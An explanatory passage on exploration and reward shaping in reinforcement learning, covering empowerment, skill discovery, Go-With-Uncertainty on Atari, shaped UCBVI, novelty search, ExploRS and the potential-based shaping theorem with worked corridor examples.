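Some methods teach the agent things it can do instead of searching for particular states. *Empowerment* measures how much control an agent has over what happens next. It is the highest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the resulting state, where mutual information is how much knowing one reveals about the other. Without randomness, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. From the starting cell of the U, the four moves can lead only to that cell or the next one, so one-step empowerment is 1 bit. From the top middle cell, they can lead to three cells, which gives 1.58 bits.

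*Diversity Is All You Need*, published by Eysenbach and colleagues in 2019, uses a related quantity to learn a set of skills. At the start of each episode the program picks a skill number z at random, and the policy acts according to that number. Another network, q, tries to guess z from the states the agent visits. The reward is

log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of picking that skill. With eight equally likely skills, a guess that gives the right one a probability of ½ earns the agent log 4, or about 1.39. If all skills look the same, q can do no better than ⅛ and the reward is zero. The agent therefore learns skills that take it to recognizably different states. Nothing in the formula favours a useful skill over a useless one.

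Bagaria and colleagues argue that most such methods learn skills that are too specific. A robot that learns to reproduce an entire scene may treat grabbing a cup as a different skill whenever something else on the table has moved. Their program detects a jump in novelty, then identifies which parts of the image account for it, for example by replacing each part with its counterpart from a less novel image and measuring how far novelty drops. It uses only those parts to define the new subgoal. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and two other tasks with sparse rewards, the method did better than a version that matched the whole image.

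*Reward-free exploration* postpones the choice of a task. In the version of Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), the agent first explores without any reward and records what its actions do. Somebody then supplies a reward function, and the program computes a good policy from the recorded data alone. With S states and A actions, the number of exploratory episodes needed to bring the policy's return within ε of the best possible grows roughly as S²A/ε², multiplied by a power of the episode length. The same data can be used for any number of reward functions. In a maze, the designer could choose the exit after the robot had finished exploring, so the exploration could not favour that exit.

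This guarantee applies to small state spaces, and it requires a reward function that the program can evaluate on recorded data. In Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, the agent instead learns a policy that spreads its time widely, which then serves as the starting point when it meets a sparse reward. Let d(s) be the share of time the policy spends in state s, with later steps counting less. The method minimizes

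J = Σ d(s)².

A robot that never leaves one cell has J = 1, while one that divides its time equally among six cells has J = 1/6, the lowest possible value for six cells. For images, the sum runs over pairs of states and gives more weight to pairs that look alike. In simulated navigation tasks, the resulting policies covered more of the environment and were better starting points than those from standard reward-free methods.

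### Go-With-Uncertainty

Training a policy to seek novelty is slow, partly because the bonuses change as the agent explores. Mhammedi and Cohan avoid this in Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU), which doesn't train a policy during exploration. It searches with a population of *particles*, each a separate copy of the game at some point in play. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, it uses four groups of 32 particles.

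1. Each particle picks a random action and mostly repeats it for 5 to 15 steps, with an occasional random substitute. It stops early if it scores.
2. Among the surviving particles in a group, the program picks the one with the highest score so far as the winner. If several are tied, the winner is the one whose current screen has the largest RND error.
3. Every particle that has failed, for instance by losing a life, becomes a clone of the winner. The other survivors continue from where they are.
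4. If all the particles in the group have failed, each returns to a state one to three saved points back in its own history.
5. After 10 to 20 such rounds, the whole group moves to the position of its current winner. A group whose best score is below the best of all groups moves to the overall winner's position.

The reset corridor, where each wrong move sends the agent back to the start, illustrates why cloning helps. Suppose eight particles each take one step per round, and a particle fails if it is sent back. About half fail in each round and then become clones of particles that moved forward. Unless all eight fail in the same round, the group advances one position per round and reaches the goal at position 20 after 20 rounds, or 160 steps in total. The chance of all eight failing in at least one of those rounds is under 8 per cent. A single random agent needs about two million steps on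 average.

Wrong moves don't always fail at once, and Mhammedi and Cohan analyse a case where they don't. Each point on the correct path has two branches, one that continues the path and one that leads into a trap. Within a trap, two thirds of moves end in immediate failure. If a fraction x of the particles is on the correct path, half of these stay on it and half enter a trap, and all of them survive that step. Only a third of the particles already in traps survive, so after cloning the fraction on the correct path is

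(x/2)/(x + (1 − x)/3) = 3x/(2 + 4x).

The share of the population on the correct path starts at 1, falls to ½, then ⅜, and settles at ¼ however long the path is. The computation needed to find the end of the path therefore grows only slightly faster than its length. This advantage depends on traps killing particles quickly, and according to the paper, any fixed search strategy takes exponential time on some tree.

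Novelty is essential to the method. When the researchers picked winners at random from the survivors, the search never completed the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The search produces a series of saved states that leads to a high score, and a second phase uses such series to train a policy. The agent starts near the end of a successful series and learns by PPO to match the score from there. Once it succeeds in at least 20 per cent of attempts, the starting point moves further back. When the starting point reaches the beginning, the requirement rises to 95 per cent. This second phase took 15 to 20 billion frames for the Atari games, equivalent to at least eight years of continuous play, compared with 400 million for the search in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

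The table shows mean scores. MEME and BYOL-Hindsight are two other strong methods that use intrinsic rewards.

| Method | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall!* | *Venture* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GowU, best series found in the search | 98,249 | 54,440 | 5,012 |
| GowU, distilled policy | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |
| Go-Explore, without game knowledge | 43,791 | 6,945 | 2,281 |
| BYOL-Hindsight (approximate) | 14,517 | 16,211 | 2,328 |
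| MEME | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |

Mhammedi and Cohan copied the other methods' scores from the original papers, so the comparison doesn't control for the amount of training, but the gaps are large. The worst of GowU's ten distillation runs on *Montezuma's Revenge* scored 130,501, about three times Go-Explore's result. GowU also explored a harder version of the games, which repeats the previous action at random a quarter of the time, whereas Go-Explore explored without this randomness.

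The researchers also tested GowU on simulated robots that see only images. Distilled policies for a robot hand succeeded in 100.0 per cent of attempts at hammering a nail, 98.1 per cent at opening a door and 95.2 per cent at moving a ball to a target. In a maze task with a four-legged "ant", the success rate was 96.1 per cent. As far as the researchers know, nobody had solved the hand tasks from images and sparse rewards without using demonstrations or existing data.

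The method depends on a simulator that can save and restore any moment. A physical robot that has dropped a ball cannot return to the instant before. Mhammedi and Cohan argue in reply that much robot training already happens in simulation, and that the finished policy runs without resets. But the method is of little use for tasks that have no good simulator.

Carlson's later paper, from July 2026, doesn't beat these scores. Its best variant reached a median of 36,000 on *Montezuma's Revenge* during exploration, against 31,400 for Go-Explore with the same budget of 60 million frames. GowU's search ran for longer, and its average had already reached 48,444 by 100 million frames.

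### What the designer still decides

Every method here needs a rule for what counts as a different state. "Go-Explore" (2019) describes collecting "interestingly different states", and somebody has to decide which differences are interesting. Without game knowledge, the program shrinks each screen to a small, coarse picture and treats identical pictures as one cell. With game knowledge, designers can build cells from the explorer's position and keys. Carlson's version of the selection rule raises a cell's score if the archive has no cell with the same position and one more key. This rule reflects the designer's belief, correct in this game, that keys help the explorer reach new places.

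The variant of *TopoExplore* that reached 36,000 also used information about doors and keys. The version without this information did no better than Go-Explore. Carlson reports that most of the gain came from prioritizing doors and keys, and that nobody has yet tested ordinary Go-Explore with the same information.

In other methods, this choice is less visible. Bagaria and colleagues observe that many of them define subgoals over variables the designer has picked, such as the agent's position on a map. An agent rewarded for reaching new positions won't practise opening drawers if none of its variables describes drawers. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* with five true-or-false statements. Four concern the explorer's location, at one of three ladders or the right-hand door,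 and the fifth concerns the key.

Using a learned representation moves the decision to the training method. Pratticò and colleagues point out that their agent spreads its time evenly over learned representations, but not necessarily over the original images. Image processing can also matter. For *Venture*, Mhammedi and Cohan added a step that preserves small bright objects when shrinking the screen, because ordinary shrinking would have blurred the dot that represents the player.

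GowU also needs a definition of failure. In the Atari games, losing a life counts as failure, and in *Pitfall!* so does losing any points. The ant fails if it flips over, even if it reaches the goal at the same moment. The researchers disabled the twenty-minute timer in *Pitfall!* during the search by rewriting the game's memory, and restored it for training and evaluation. Most of these choices reflect the researchers' beliefs about what makes a search succeed. For example, an upside-down ant is stuck, so continuing from there would waste time.

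For the hand tasks, Mhammedi and Cohan also gave a one-off reward of 1 when the hand first touched the door handle, hammer or ball. Losing contact afterwards counted as failure. The program read these contacts from the simulator's internal data, which the final policy cannot see. The researchers acknowledge that this goes beyond a purely sparse reward, although it is far simpler than the usual shaping. They did not report how the search performs without it, so the hand results don't show that novelty alone is enough. The second phase trains the policy only on completing the task, but the contact reward can still affect which solutions the agent starts learning from.

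The GowU researchers also had to decide whether to allow three ways of scoring in *Montezuma's Revenge*. During the search, GowU found a previously unknown bug. If the explorer jumps from a rope onto the skull's platform while carrying a key, the game uses up the key and awards points. The key eventually reappears in the first room, so the explorer can repeat the trick forever. The researchers wrote a detector for this jump and marked any particle that performed it as failed. They also discarded evaluation runs that collected at least thirty consecutive rewards of 1,000 points, a sign that the agent was exploiting a known loophole in the treasure room. But they allowed policies to wait in the early rooms for the key to reappear, which produced some of the highest scores.

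The game awards points for all three. Mhammedi and Cohan treated them differently because the bug traps the agent on one level, whereas waiting for the key is sometimes necessary to advance. This reasoning depends on the objective being to progress through the game, which can't be inferred from the score alone. Here the designers' view of proper play shaped the results, even though the method doesn't train with intrinsic rewards and uses no shaping reward on this game.

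### Asking a language model what is interesting

An agent could do far more new things than anyone would want it to learn. An agent that can stack two blocks could stack them in every colour combination, and a count would register each one as new. *OMNI*, which Zhang, Lehman and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to filter out such trivial variations. The name stands for "open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness". The language model receives a description of what the agent can already do and judges which tasks would be interesting to learn next. *OMNI* combines this judgement with a measure of how quickly the agent is improving at each task. A 2024 successor, *OMNI-EPIC*, uses a language model to write new tasks as code, including the reward for completing them.

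*Intelligent Go-Explore*, published by Lu, Hu and Clune in 2025, applies the idea to the archive. As Carlson describes it, a large pretrained model chooses which state to return to, what to try there, and which discoveries are interesting enough to keep. These choices replace Go-Explore's hand-written rules, but each one requires a call to the model.

These methods deliberately bring human preferences back into exploration. A visit count doesn't measure whether stacking blocks matters to people, but a language model has learned from text in which people discuss what they find worthwhile. The preferences need not be those of the person who built the agent, who may only have chosen the model and written its instructions, but they can still determine which tasks the agent practises and which it never attempts.

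## How shaping rewards narrow the search

Novelty bonuses send an agent to the places it has visited least, but designers often know more about where to look. A robot given the hint that the exit is somewhere to the left, for example, could leave most of the right-hand side unexplored. Gupta and colleagues built an algorithm that uses such hints and proved how much they can reduce the search.

### Ruling out half a corridor

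The robot starts in the middle of an eleven-cell corridor. The exit is at the left end, five steps away, and the right half is a dead end. Stepping into the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. The discount factor γ is 0.8. Under the best policy, the starting cell has a value of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The next cell to the right is six steps from the exit and has a value of about 0.33, so stepping right from the start is worth 0.8 × 0.33, or about 0.26.

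The robot isn't given these numbers. If it uses an optimistic algorithm such as R-max, it initially values a step to the right at 0.8 times the highest possible return of 1, and it keeps searching the right half until experience lowers that estimate.

Now suppose the designer supplies a rough value for every cell. Gupta and colleagues write Ṽ(s) for this hint and V*(s) for the true value under the best policy. They measure the quality of the hint by a factor β, unrelated to the bonus size β used earlier, for which

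Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s).

If the hint for a cell is 0.3 and β is 1.5, the true value lies between 0.3 and 0.45. With a β of 1, the hint would equal the true value.

With β = 1.5, the upper limit for the cell to the right of the start is between 0.33 and 0.49, depending on the hint. Stepping right is therefore worth at most 0.8 × 0.49 = 0.39, less than the 0.41 available on the left. The robot can reach the five right-hand cells only by taking that step, so it can ignore them and search only the remaining six.

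A vaguer hint may rule out nothing. With β = 1.9, the upper limit could be as high as 0.62, and 0.8 × 0.62 is 0.50, so the right half might still be the better choice. A wrong step and the step back multiply the return by 0.64 in this corridor, so the hint is certain to exclude the right half only if β is below 1/0.64, or about 1.56.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

Gupta and colleagues modified UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), an exploration method that relies on visit counts. Their version, UCBVI-Shaped, does the following in each episode.

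1. From its records, the program estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.
2. It adds a bonus to the reward for each action. In plain UCBVI, the bonus is proportional to H/√N, where H is the length of an episode and N is how often the agent has tried that action in that state. The shaped version uses the hint in place of H, so the bonus is roughly proportional to Ṽ/√N.
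3. It computes Q-values by working backwards from the last step, and lowers the value of any state that exceeds βṼ to that limit.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

The change in step 2 is called *bonus scaling*. With a constant of 0.1, as in the experiments below, a state with a hint of 0.8 earns a bonus of 0.08 on the first visit, and one with a hint of 0.1 earns 0.01. The promising state's bonus falls to 0.01 only on its 64th visit. The agent can still visit unpromising states, but it has much less incentive to.

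The change in step 3, *value clipping*, excludes whole regions. The bonuses and limits keep every estimate at or above the true value with high probability. In the corridor, the estimate for stepping left therefore stays at 0.41 or more even if the robot has never seen the exit. As the robot tries stepping right, the bonus for that step shrinks, and its estimate drops towards its limit of 0.39. Once that estimate falls below 0.41, the robot never steps right again, whether or not it has explored the right half.

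For the general result, Gupta and colleagues pick a margin Δ (delta) and mark every action whose upper limit is at least Δ below the state's true value. They then exclude every state that the agent can reach only by taking a marked action. The remaining states form the effective state space, S_remain. The agent can enter the excluded region only through marked actions that start from a remaining state, like the step to the right in the corridor. D is the number of these actions.

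With S states, A actions and T episodes, and with Ṽmax for the largest hint, the regret is at most a constant times the sum of two terms:

- Hβ Ṽmax × √(S_remain × A × T × L)
- β² Ṽmax² × √(H × D) × L × min(√(S × A)/Δ, β Ṽmax √(H × D)/Δ²)

L grows logarithmically with the size of the task and the number of episodes. The bound holds with high probability for the Δ that makes the sum smallest, and it leaves out some lower-order terms.

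The first term comes from exploring the remaining states and grows with the square root of the number of episodes. If the hint leaves 100 states out of 10,000, this term falls to a tenth of its size. The second term comes from discovering that the excluded region is worthless. It grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes, but it depends heavily on the margin, Δ. In the corridor with β = 1.5, the margin can range from 0.016 to 0.147, depending on where the hint falls within its permitted range. The number of visits needed to reject an action grows with 1/Δ², so it can vary by a factor of about 81.

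The bound shows how the number of tries grows, but is far too loose to predict how long training will take. The proof allows up to 8,192 × β² × Ṽmax² × ln(2SAT/δ)/Δ² tries of a marked action, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 200 states, four actions, hints of at most 1, β = 1.5, δ = 0.1 and a generous margin of 0.5, this is about 1.9 million tries of a single bad action over ten million episodes. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that the unshaped bound they built on isn't the best known. Their result is a clear improvement only when the hint excludes a large part of the state space.

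The theorem is also restricted to episodes of fixed length without discounting, although the researchers illustrate it with a discounted chain much like the corridor here. It treats the same cell at two different time steps as two states. It also assumes that the program is given the reward function, so the robot would only have to discover where its moves lead, not which cell is the exit. The robot in the earlier examples had to discover both.

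### Three mazes

Gupta and colleagues tested the algorithm in an open grid of size 8, a corridor maze of 10 by 10 cells, and a double corridor of 10 by 20. In the double corridor, the agent starts in the middle, the goal is on the left, and the right side is irrelevant. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The researchers made the hints by multiplying each state's true value by a random factor, with β set to 1.5 or 1.9 in the main comparison.

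The full algorithm had the lowest regret in all three mazes. The version with clipping alone usually came next, followed by bonus scaling alone and plain UCBVI. This order suggests that excluding regions matters more than shrinking bonuses. The researchers published regret only as curves, averaged over three runs per setting, so the ranking is better supported than the size of any gain.

The hint's effect depended heavily on the layout. The gain was large in the double corridor, where the hint let the agent skip the right half, and much smaller in the single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way anyway. Poor hints did little harm in the open grid until they became very inaccurate, because many routes lead to the goal. They slowed learning considerably in the corridors, where one badly underrated cell on the only route is enough to delay the agent.

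No designer has the true value function, so these experiments show how accurate a hint must be but not whether a person could supply one. Gupta and colleagues argue that people often could. They suggest using the distance to the goal when its position is roughly known, the values an agent learned in a simulator, or a rough route from a motion-planning program. For tasks that involve moving objects, they suggest the sum of the distances between the objects. They also say that no shaping method can improve on the unshaped bounds without some such information about the best policy or its value.

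A designer who doesn't know β can let the program choose it. The program starts with several candidate values, tries one in each episode, and chooses those that bring higher returns more often. In the mazes, this worked about as well as knowing β in advance, except when the hints were very inaccurate.

### What a wrong hint costs

The same limits that keep the robot out of the right half could also keep it away from the exit if they are too low. Suppose the hint sets a limit of 0.30 on the cell to the left of the start, whose true value is 0.51. Once the bonus has faded, the robot's estimate for stepping left is 0.8 × 0.30, or 0.24. If there is nothing on the right, its estimate for that side eventually drops below 0.24, and it turns back and finds the exit after some wasted effort.

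But suppose the first cell on the right contains a reward of 0.3 that ends the run. The robot now steps right every time and collects 0.3, although going left would be worth 0.41. More training doesn't correct this, because the program applies the limit again after every update. Doubling β would correct it, since the estimate for stepping left would then be as high as 0.48 and the robot would explore that side. A high β is therefore safer, but it narrows the search less.

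The robot in this example is acting on its designer's false belief about the left side of the corridor. It isn't acting on the designer's preferences, because the designer would have preferred the 0.41.

Mistakes in the bonus do less lasting harm because the bonus shrinks with every visit. Gupta and colleagues compared their algorithm with the common practice of adding the hint to the reward at full strength throughout training. When the hint was misleading, the agent that received it at full strength got stuck away from the goal, while the agent whose hint faded reached the goal. In another test, in the corridor maze, they added random noise to the hints. Regret rose with the noise, but even the noisiest hints were better than none. Random noise is a mild test, though, because it raises the hints for some cells and lowers them for others. A hint that is wrong in the same direction along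 a whole route is more dangerous.

### The deceptive maze

The best-known demonstration of such a hint comes from evolutionary computation, where a program keeps the better candidates in a population and makes altered copies of them. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved neural networks to drive a simulated robot through two mazes. One version of the program favoured networks whose robot finished closest to the goal, measured in a straight line. Another, which they called *novelty search*, ignored the goal and favoured networks whose robot finished far from where earlier robots had finished.

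The harder maze had dead ends close to the goal, and the only path to the goal first led away from it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in only 3 of 40, about as often as choosing networks at random, which solved it in 4. Researchers call such an objective *deceptive* because following it leads away from the solution. Novelty search and rewarding closeness both solved the easier maze, but novelty search needed only about a third as many trials.

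Novelty search depended on the maze's walls to limit where a robot could finish. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, so that a robot could wander off into empty space, novelty search nearly always failed too, because there were endless new places to finish that had nothing to do with the goal. A shaping reward might have steered the search away from most of them.

One can reply that rewarding progress is still a good idea and that the fault lies in the distance measure. In the U-shaped maze, straight-line distance is misleading for the first two steps, but the number of steps left along the corridors falls from 6 to 0 without ever increasing. A robot rewarded for reducing that number would drive directly out, and the same should hold for Lehman and Stanley's maze.

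The reply is correct, but a designer who can measure distance along the corridors already has a map, so there is no route left to discover. The agent may still have to learn how to steer. In problems without a map, the designer often can't tell which early steps will look like steps backwards.

Much also depends on how the program uses the distance. A straight line is never longer than the path through a maze, so its length can serve as a lower limit on the number of steps left, even where it is misleading as a score. Suppose the robot in the U knows where each move leads and starts with the straight-line distance as its estimate for each cell. At each step, it picks the move that leads to the cell with the lowest estimate, then raises the estimate for the cell it is in to one more than that lowest estimate. It first pushes against a wall, because staying put has an estimate of 2.00 and moving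 right has one of 2.24. This raises the starting cell's estimate to 3.00, so the robot then moves right. It wastes one more step against a wall in the top middle cell and gets out after eight steps, two more than the shortest route.

Lehman and Stanley's program had no such correction. It scored each network by where its robot finished, and networks whose robots had begun to move along the right path got low scores and tended to die out.

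### Learning the hint from success

If a designer's hints can mislead the agent, the agent might learn its own. Methods vary greatly in how much the designer then has to know. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) also studies the opposite case, in which a teacher already knows the best policy and adjusts the rewards to the learner's current behaviour. In a simplified analysis, the teacher penalizes at least the worst remaining action in every state in each round. A robot with four moves would then learn the teacher's policy within four rounds, however large the maze, without having to search for a policy itself.

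Other methods start with only the task reward. Self-supervised Online Reward Shaping (SORS), published by Memarian and colleagues in 2021, ranks the agent's attempts by the task reward they earned and trains a denser reward that reproduces the ranking. Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient (LIRPG), published by Zheng, Oh and Singh in 2018, adjusts an added reward so that the agent's next policy update will bring it more task reward. Both learn from differences in task reward, so neither can start until the agent has earned some.

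Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, published in 2022, combine a learned shaping reward with a novelty bonus to get past this point. Their method, ExploRS, trains the agent on

training reward = task reward + learned shaping reward + novelty bonus.

The learned part of the shaping reward rises for an action when the attempt goes on to earn more task reward than usual from that state, and falls when it earns less. Suppose the robot in the U usually gets a return of 0.2 from the top middle cell, but on one attempt it moves right and gets 0.66. The shaping reward for moving right in that cell then increases relative to the other moves. If every attempt has earned 0, the learned part has no differences to learn from, so only the novelty bonus guides the search.

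Devidze and colleagues analyse this combination in a chain of nodes. The agent starts in the middle, and each action moves it one node left or right. Moving off either end of the chain ends the attempt, with a reward of 1 at the right end and nothing at the left. The table gives the number of time steps needed to learn the best policy with 20 nodes on each side of the start. The last column comes from a separate calculation, explained below.

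| Help given to the agent | Stated result | Expected steps if the agent tosses a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| None | at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 | about 7,490 |
| Learned shaping only | at least 2¹⁹ = 524,288 | about 821 |
| Novelty bonus only | 840 | not applicable |
| Both | at most 42 | not applicable |

The two exponential figures can't be right. A wrong move in this chain sets the agent back by only one node, as in the step-back corridor, where a random agent needed 420 steps. An agent that starts in the middle and moves at random reaches the right-hand end about half the time, but the proof, which Devidze gives in full, puts the chance of success at no more than 1 in 524,288 per attempt. The proof counts only one path of each possible length, although many different paths lead from the middle to the end.

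The correct numbers follow from standard results on random walks. The agent can see the reward from the last node and always moves right there, so it only has to reach node 20 by random walk. An attempt lasts 420 steps on average before the agent reaches node 20 or falls off the left end, and it succeeds with probability 21/41. The first success therefore takes an average of 820 steps, plus one to collect the reward. After each success, the agent learns to move right at one more node, so the random part of the next walk is one node shorter. With m nodes left to cross at random, the next success takes m(21 + m) + (21 − m) steps on average. Summing this for m from 20 down to 1 gives 7,490 steps.

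The other two results don't depend on this mistake. With the novelty bonus alone, the agent keeps alternating between the two ends, walking straight to each. A trip to both ends takes 42 steps, and each visit to the right-hand end moves the value of the reward back by one node, so the agent needs 20 trips, or 840 steps. When learned shaping is added, the first success produces a shaping reward for every node on the successful route, so the agent has learned the route after at most 42 steps.

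In this chain, the novelty bonus leads the agent to the reward. The shaping reward then solves the credit assignment problem, but it doesn't indicate which end to try. A designer who knew that the reward was on the right could save the agent only one 21-step trip to the left. In a maze with hundreds of branches, knowing where to look would save far more steps.

The result also depends on a simplified setup in which moves in the chain always succeed and the learner knows where each action leads before taking it. Each visit multiplies the novelty bonus by a factor λ (lambda), and the figure of 42 holds only if λ² ≤ γ²⁰. With γ = 0.99, λ can be at most about 0.90.

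Devidze and colleagues also ran experiments without these simplifications. They used a chain with 20 nodes on the right and 40 on the left, where moves went wrong 5 per cent of the time, a small world of four rooms, and a task in which the agent had to pick up the one correct key out of ten before going to the goal. In each task, ExploRS learned faster than agents using only a novelty bonus or only learned shaping, and faster than adapted versions of SORS and LIRPG. The researchers averaged 20 or 30 runs per method but note that the tasks were simple.

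They then added a small distraction to each task, a reward of 0.01 in the wrong place, compared with 1 at the goal. In the key task, the agent could collect the small reward by going to the goal with the wrong key. The three methods that learned a shaping reward without a novelty bonus now did worse than training with no shaping. If an agent has only found the 0.01, that is its best result so far, and the learned shaping reward draws it back to the same place. With the novelty bonus, ExploRS kept exploring long enough to find the larger reward.

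With learned shaping, the designer therefore no longer chooses the route to reward, but still writes the task reward and, in ExploRS, decides which states to group together when counting visits. Any flaw in the task reward carries over to the shaping reward. If the task reward gives 0.01 for arriving with the wrong key, the program learns to reward the steps that lead there.

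## Shaping that leaves the task unchanged

If an agent gets a shaping reward for progress and can repeat the same progress, it may earn more from the shaping reward than from the task. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that building the shaping reward from a potential function prevents this. Such a reward changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

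### Paid to go back and forth

A robot stands at the closed end of a corridor, 10 steps from the exit. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. The discount factor γ is 0.99. The designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for each step toward the exit and nothing for a step away.

A robot that goes straight to the exit gets 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, for the task and about 0.96 in discounted bonuses, a total of 1.87. A robot that steps forward and back forever never reaches the exit, but it collects the bonus on every other step:

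0.1 + 0.99² × 0.1 + 0.99⁴ × 0.1 + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03.

Going back and forth is therefore worth much more than leaving. (In the classic real case, from 1998, a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles.) Reducing the bonus to 0.02 would make leaving the best policy again. But if γ were 0.999, the bonus would have to be as low as about 0.002, and in a complicated task the designer might be unable to work out the limit.

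Now suppose the designer gives each cell a potential, Φ(s) (phi), of −0.1 times the number of steps left. The start has a potential of −1.0, the next cell −0.9, and the exit 0. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The first step forward gives 0.99 × (−0.9) + 1.0 = 0.109, and stepping back again gives −0.09. A robot that pushes against the end wall gets 0.01 each time. The table compares the returns.

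| What the robot does | Exit reward only | With 0.1 per forward step | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the exit | 0.91 | 1.87 | 1.91 |
| Steps forward and back forever | 0 | 5.03 | 1.00 |
| Pushes against the end wall forever | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

With the potential, every return is exactly 1 higher than under the exit reward alone. Looping earns no more than standing still, and going to the exit keeps its lead of 0.91.

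### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the robot visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every later potential except the last. After T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks toward zero as the run continues, so the sum approaches −Φ(s₀) wherever the robot goes. In the corridor, this value is 1.

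If chance affects where actions lead, every possible run still shifts by this amount, and so does the average. For every policy, the value V and the Q-value Q therefore become

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* derives this from the Bellman equation, which sets an action's optimal Q-value equal to the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task.

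The gaps in return between policies don't change either. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best return under the task reward also falls 0.05 short under the training reward, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. The proof doesn't depend on where actions lead, so the designer doesn't need to know the maze's layout. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that any change to the reward function that shifts the return of every run from a given state by the same constant must be potential-based shaping.

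### Where a run ends

The leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes only if the run goes on forever. Most training runs end, and *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the term can then change the best policy. In its example, an agent starts in a state with a potential of 0 and chooses between two final states. The first gives a task reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With γ = 0.99, the training reward is 990 for the first and 109.9 for the second. The agent makes the wrong choice whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

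Grześ's remedy sets the potential to 0 wherever a run stops, including when time runs out. A cell keeps its ordinary potential if the robot is only passing through. Suppose runs in the corridor stop after 50 steps. Without the remedy, a robot still at the start when time runs out gets a total of 0.39 from shaping, and one that is one cell short of the exit gets 0.94. Shaping would then reward finishing near the exit, which the task reward does not. With the remedy, both robots get 1.00 from shaping.

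Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, note that a final state can also be modelled as one that the agent enters and never leaves. In Grześ's example, the agent would get 0.99 × 1,000 − 1,000 = −10 on every step it spent in the worthless state. Discounted to the moment of entry, these penalties total −990 and exactly cancel the reward for entering. A program that stops the run never applies those penalties, so it has to set the final potential to 0.

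For the proof to hold when γ is 1, Ng, Harada and Russell also assume that every policy eventually reaches a final state where rewards stop, and that this state has a potential of 0.

### Whether other shaping rewards are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal.

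Jenner and colleagues prove that if a bounded shaping reward isn't built from a potential, there are two endless routes from the same state along which its discounted total differs. For example, the forward bonus of 0.1 gives a total of 5.03 for looping and 0 for pushing against the wall. The shaping reward breaks the tie when both routes have the same task return, and it can reverse their order when the task slightly favours the route with less shaping reward.

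The original converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about the *dynamics*, meaning where each action leads. As far as this designer knows, the robot might teleport from any cell to any other. Real designers usually know more. They may know that a maze is a grid, for example, and be unsure only about where its walls are. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping is still the only added reward with the guarantee in such cases, provided that whenever two next states are possible, different actions might lead to them.

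Under the converse, a shaping reward that isn't built from a potential can still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task. The bonus of 0.02 does so in this corridor with γ = 0.99, but there is no guarantee that it would in a different corridor or with a different discount factor. In a task that never ends, a reward of 1 for every optimal action and 0 for all others also keeps the best policies the same, but the designer must already know the optimal actions to write it.

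### Shaping as a starting estimate

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. One starts with all its Q-values at 0 and receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping rewards, but its Q-value for each action in state s starts at the potential Φ(s).

Suppose both robots take the first step along the corridor, with a learning rate of 0.5. The robot with shaping gets a reward of 0.109, so its Q-value for that step rises by 0.5 × 0.109 = 0.0545. The other robot gets a reward of 0, but its old estimate was −1.0 and its update target is 0.99 × (−0.9) = −0.891. The target is 0.109 higher than the old estimate, so its Q-value also rises by 0.0545.

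Wiewiora proved by induction that this continues for as long as the two have the same experiences. If all their Q-values have changed by equal amounts so far, the next update is also equal. The two robots' Q-values in any state s therefore always differ by Φ(s). Because this difference is the same for every action, it doesn't change which action has the highest Q-value or the gaps between actions. Epsilon-greedy depends only on which action is highest, and *softmax*, a rule that gives an action more probability the further its Q-value exceeds the others, depends only on the gaps. The two robots therefore choose each action with the same probability throughout training.

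Instead of adding potential-based shaping, a designer could give the agent an initial guess about how promising each state is and let the agent revise it. Q-learning reaches the correct values from any starting point if the agent tries every action often enough and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace, so the guess eventually stops mattering. The bonus for forward steps continues to matter because the agent receives 0.1 for each one, however long it trains.

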